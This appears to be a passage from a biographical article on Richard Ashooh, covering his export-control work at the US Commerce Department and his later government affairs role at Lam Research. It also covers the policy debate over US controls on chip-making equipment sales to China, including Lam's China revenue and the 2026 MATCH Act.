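**Technical standards.** Standards organizations write the specifications that let equipment from different companies work together, and Huawei takes part in many of these organizations. After Huawei's 2019 listing, American engineers were unsure whether explaining a proposal at a meeting with Huawei's staff counted as an illegal export. Some companies wanted clearer guidance, and BIS worried that American proposals would not get full consideration if US firms could not take part.

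In June, Ashooh signed *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), which let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a license, but only to help develop or revise a standard. The rule changed only the entries for Huawei and its affiliates, though many other companies were on the list. The U.S. Department of Commerce was therefore too optimistic when it said the rule returned American industry to its position before Huawei's listing. HSToday, reporting on a later rule, wrote that companies had told BIS they were still uncertain about standards bodies with listed members.

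This was a concession more to American companies than to Huawei. It probably had support outside Commerce too, since the committee that manages the Entity List normally has to agree unanimously to change an existing entry.

Freifeld (2020) reported for Reuters that Ashooh "played a role" in General Electric being able to keep supplying engines for a new Chinese passenger airplane. She did not describe the role, so it is unclear whether he pushed for the sales, settled a dispute between departments or simply handled the license. In 2017 he had used jet engines as his example of a dual-use technology.

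### Resignation

Freifeld reported on July 1, 2020 that Ashooh had resigned, and described him as a "moderating voice" in the administration on restrictions against Chinese companies. People who knew him told her he was neither a hardliner nor a dove. The rules he signed fit that description, since they eased the restrictions on Huawei in standards work but also put Hikvision on the Entity List. By the time he resigned, Ross was the only Senate-confirmed political appointee at Commerce who had served longer.

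Kevin Wolf, Ashooh's predecessor, called him "thoughtful and rational, neither an ideologue nor a pushover" and said Ashooh had tried to run the system properly. Wolf was not a neutral judge, because he had held the job during the Obama administration's export control reform, which Ashooh had praised at his confirmation hearing.

Advocates of stricter controls criticized that reform. Nikakhtar (2023), who had been Ashooh's acting superior in 2019, told a House committee that it had loosened many controls on dual-use goods and that the United States had "systematically failed to protect its most critical assets". She was criticizing two decades of policy, not Ashooh personally, but she plainly did not share his favorable view of the reform.

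The Commerce Department confirmed that Ashooh's resignation would take effect on July 16, 2020. Its spokesman declined to give a reason.

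## Government affairs at Lam Research since 2020

Ashooh joined Lam Research in 2020, after his resignation from the Commerce Department took effect that July. His biographies don't give the month he joined. Lam needs US licenses for some of its sales to China, and his former office at Commerce handled applications for such licenses.

Ashooh's earlier title at Lam was vice president of global government affairs, according to the Carsey School of Public Policy and PLI. He later became corporate vice president of global trade and government affairs. A speaker biography from SEMICON Korea, a chip-industry trade show, says this larger job covers trade compliance, legislation, regulation and public policy. He is therefore responsible for both the compliance staff who work out which shipments need a license and the government affairs staff who try to influence the rules.

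He held the larger post in October 2025, and there are no later reports of him leaving it. Taylor Sholler, a former congressional staffer, leads Lam's political advocacy strategy, according to *Taylor Sholler, Lam Research*, a biography from the industry's trade association, SEMI.

### Restrictions on former officials

For one year after a senior official leaves office, federal law bars him from contacting his former department on someone else's behalf to seek official action. Ashooh could not make such contacts with the Commerce Department until July 2021. He could still work for Lam, advise its managers on export rules and lobby Congress. The law also permanently bars a former official from representing anyone before the government in a specific case, such as a single company's license application, that he personally worked on in office.

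Under an executive order of January 2017, Trump's appointees pledged not to lobby their former agency for five years, which would have kept Ashooh from lobbying Commerce until July 2025. But Trump revoked the order as he left office in January 2021, releasing former appointees from the pledge. The pledge therefore restricted Ashooh for about six months, and the one-year rule restricted him for about six months after that.

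Neither rule prevented him from taking the job. Companies must name their lobbyists in quarterly reports to Congress, but an executive who spends less than a fifth of his time lobbying does not have to register. Ashooh's title therefore does not show whether he is a registered lobbyist.

### Lam's machines and AI chips

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography machine, which Lam does not make, projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top. An etching machine then cuts away the film wherever the pattern leaves it exposed, and other machines strip off the coating and clean the wafer. The factory repeats these steps many times to make an advanced chip. Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp* ranks Lam first in etching and second in deposition.

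AI computers need logic chips to do the calculations and memory chips to hold the data. Etching is especially important for memory. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI processors, is a stack of memory chips connected through tiny holes etched in the silicon and filled with metal. Making flash storage requires etching narrow holes straight down through a hundred or more layers. Lam also sells equipment for packaging, the stage that joins memory and processors into one unit.

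Governments control exports of these machines because one machine can make chips for years, while blocking a shipment of chips stops only those chips. There are also few main suppliers, and most are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Alan Estevez, who led BIS under President Biden, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that he would be "very concerned" about China making comparable AI chips if it had the right equipment. Without it, he said, Chinese companies have to link weaker chips in more complicated ways, which uses more power and costs more.

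### US controls from October 2022 to 2026

Ashooh had left government more than two years before the main controls on chip-making equipment began. In October 2022, BIS required licenses for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced logic or memory chips. It also barred Americans from supporting those factories without a license. Tech Wire Asia's *US chip ban on China may cost Lam Research a staggering US$2.5bn* (2022) reported that Lam could no longer ship to the affected customers, even if it had already shipped part of a machine.

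BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, partly to stop Chinese companies from buying through other countries. In December 2024 it restricted more types of equipment and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory itself. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* called the changes "a bombshell".

In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Until then, a listed chipmaker's subsidiary could often buy equipment if the subsidiary itself was not on the list. That November, the government suspended this "affiliate rule" for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

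In 2026 the Commerce Department also ordered Lam and other American suppliers to halt some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to Yahoo Finance's *US Export Curbs On Hua Hong Test Applied Materials China Exposure*. It sent the order by letter, which lets BIS require a license from particular companies without publishing a rule.

### Lam's revenue from China

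China supplied 35 percent of Lam's revenue in the quarter that ended on September 27, 2026, or $2.89 billion, as EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026) reported. The share has moved up and down rather than falling steadily:

| Quarter ending | China's share of Lam's revenue |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 30% |
| September 2025 | 43% |
| March 2026 | 34% |
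| June 2026 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 35% |

In October 2022, Lam expected the controls to cost it as much as $2.5 billion in sales. Three years later, Lam Research (2025) told investors that the affiliate rule would cost it about $200 million in the December quarter. Its estimate for 2026 was $600 million, according to Zacks' *Will LRCX's China Revenue Drop Below 30% Hurt 2026 Growth Outlook?*, and it forecast that China's share of its revenue would fall below 30 percent that year. The share was above 30 percent in two of the first three quarters of 2026. The suspension of the affiliate rule, which came after the forecast, probably helped.

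In dollars, Lam's sales to China have nearly doubled since the controls began, from about $1.5 billion in the September 2022 quarter. Chinese factories could still buy machines for less advanced chips, and they bought many. Lam's estimates could still be right, because its sales might have grown even faster without the controls. Demand elsewhere has grown too. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) reports that chief executive Tim Archer credited AI-driven demand for the record September quarter, in which total revenue reached $8.22 billion.

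### Ashooh's public remarks

Few of Ashooh's public remarks since leaving government are on record. SEMICON Korea has listed him for two speaking slots, but the listings give neither a date nor a summary of his remarks. SEMI's *Executive Panel* (2025) gives the fullest account, summarizing a discussion at the SEMICON West trade show on October 7, 2025. He appeared there with executives from Intel, the chip designer Arm, the Dutch lithography company ASML and the materials supplier Entegris.

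Ashooh said that government regulations often cannot keep pace with innovation, a point similar to one he had made to BIS's industry advisers in 2017. He called the United States "the most innovative environment in the world", but said that China can advance in spurts because when its government makes something a priority, "the support will be there for it". He also said that China had more leverage in 2025 than during the first Trump administration, though the summary of his remarks gives no detail about the kind of leverage.

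The panel also discussed what it would mean to "win" the AI race. Ashooh defined winning as seeing only customers in front of you instead of competitors. This commercial definition doesn't address whether some customers are themselves a danger, which is the question that most divides people over equipment controls.

The panel as a whole asked for policies to make trade smoother, and Liu and Kuo (2025), in *SEMICON West 2025*, reported a call for stable policy to counter China. ASML's Frank Heemskerk said the best government policies were often boring. Ashooh did not ask for looser or tighter controls on equipment in his reported remarks.

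### The dispute over equipment controls

In an October 2026 financial filing, Lam said that US licensing requirements had reduced its revenue from China and exposed it to more foreign competition, though it did not name the competitors. The industry argues more broadly that if only American companies face a restriction, Chinese factories will buy from other suppliers, so China will still get the machines and American companies will have less money for research.

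Some of the best evidence for the first part of that argument comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, its 2025 report on sales by the five largest toolmakers, found that non-US companies had substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese firms as Washington added controls on American companies.

Repairs give foreign companies another advantage. Suppose an advanced memory factory in China bought one etching machine from Lam and another from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese rival, before the 2022 controls. If both machines break down, only Tokyo Electron can send an engineer. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this difference "a major gap in export controls". The factory keeps running on Japanese equipment and has a good reason to buy more of it.

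According to Quartr's *Lam Research (LRCX) UBS Global Technology and AI Conference summary* (2026), Lam's managers said that export controls had shifted demand to Chinese toolmakers. But they expected new restrictions to make it harder for those toolmakers to buy from outside China, which could help foreign companies.

The argument about research money is weaker, at least for the recent losses. Lam Research's *Quarterly Report 10-Q* (2025) shows that the company spent $576 million on research and development in the September 2025 quarter, about 11 percent of its revenue. At that rate, losing $600 million in sales over a year would cut its research budget by about $65 million, or roughly 3 percent. Losing the Chinese market completely would be far more serious.

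The Select Committee found that companies now under US restrictions accounted for 45 percent of the combined China revenue of four of the five toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. Five restricted chip companies were among the top customers of every toolmaker. The committee concluded from this that the industry was equipping the companies that most worried the US government.

These figures suggest that the rules allowed a large trade, but they do not show that the sales were illegal. The committee counted companies on three government lists, including one of Chinese military companies and one that restricts investment. Of the three, only the Entity List requires a license for exports. The 45 percent also covers companies that were restricted by the time of the report, some of which may have bought the machines before they were restricted.

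According to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*, the committee also reported that China spent $38 billion on imported chip-making equipment in 2024. That was 39 percent of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue. The committee recommended wider bans, especially on immersion lithography machines, which print fine patterns through a thin film of water.

Supporters of controls also reject the claim that restrictions pushed China into making its own equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. AMEC, which makes etching machines, received state investment in 2015. Estevez likewise answered the industry by citing the industrial plan China published in 2015. This is good evidence that China wanted to replace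 foreign suppliers anyway. Controls may still have sped up the effort, since a Chinese factory that can buy from Lam has less reason to try a local machine.

Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants narrow restrictions and sustained investment at home.

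### The MATCH Act

The industry and advocates of tighter export limits both object to foreign companies facing looser rules. The industry can use the gap to argue against restrictions that apply only to Americans, while the advocates want foreign companies to face the same restrictions.

The second approach is the basis of the MATCH Act, which Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced in April 2026. His office's announcement, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), lists the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat from Ashooh's home state, among the bill's sponsors. The bill would give allies a deadline to match American controls. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, much as it had applied them to foreign chip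 factories through the 2020 rule on Huawei.

The bill would help Lam by reducing its rivals' advantage in repairs. But it would also write restrictions on five Chinese companies into law, so that no later administration could relax them without Congress, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains. Lam, Applied Materials and KLA, the three big American toolmakers, together earned $19 billion in China in 2025.

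An early version of the bill would also have imposed a countrywide ban on selling China cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. Lam makes these machines. According to an anonymous website about the bill, *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress*, industry lobbying got this ban removed within two weeks. Reuters, in a story carried by Stockopedia, named Lam among the companies lobbying on the bill, but did not report what Lam had asked for or mention Ashooh. Micron, an American memory maker and a major Lam customer, has pushed for the bill, which would cut off access to equipment for companies including Micron's Chinese competitors.

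In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced the measures. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the sponsors needed no further approvals after his. The version he approved gives allies 150 days to align their controls. Negotiators had also softened the rule on repairs, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright. Congress had not yet voted on the final defense bill.
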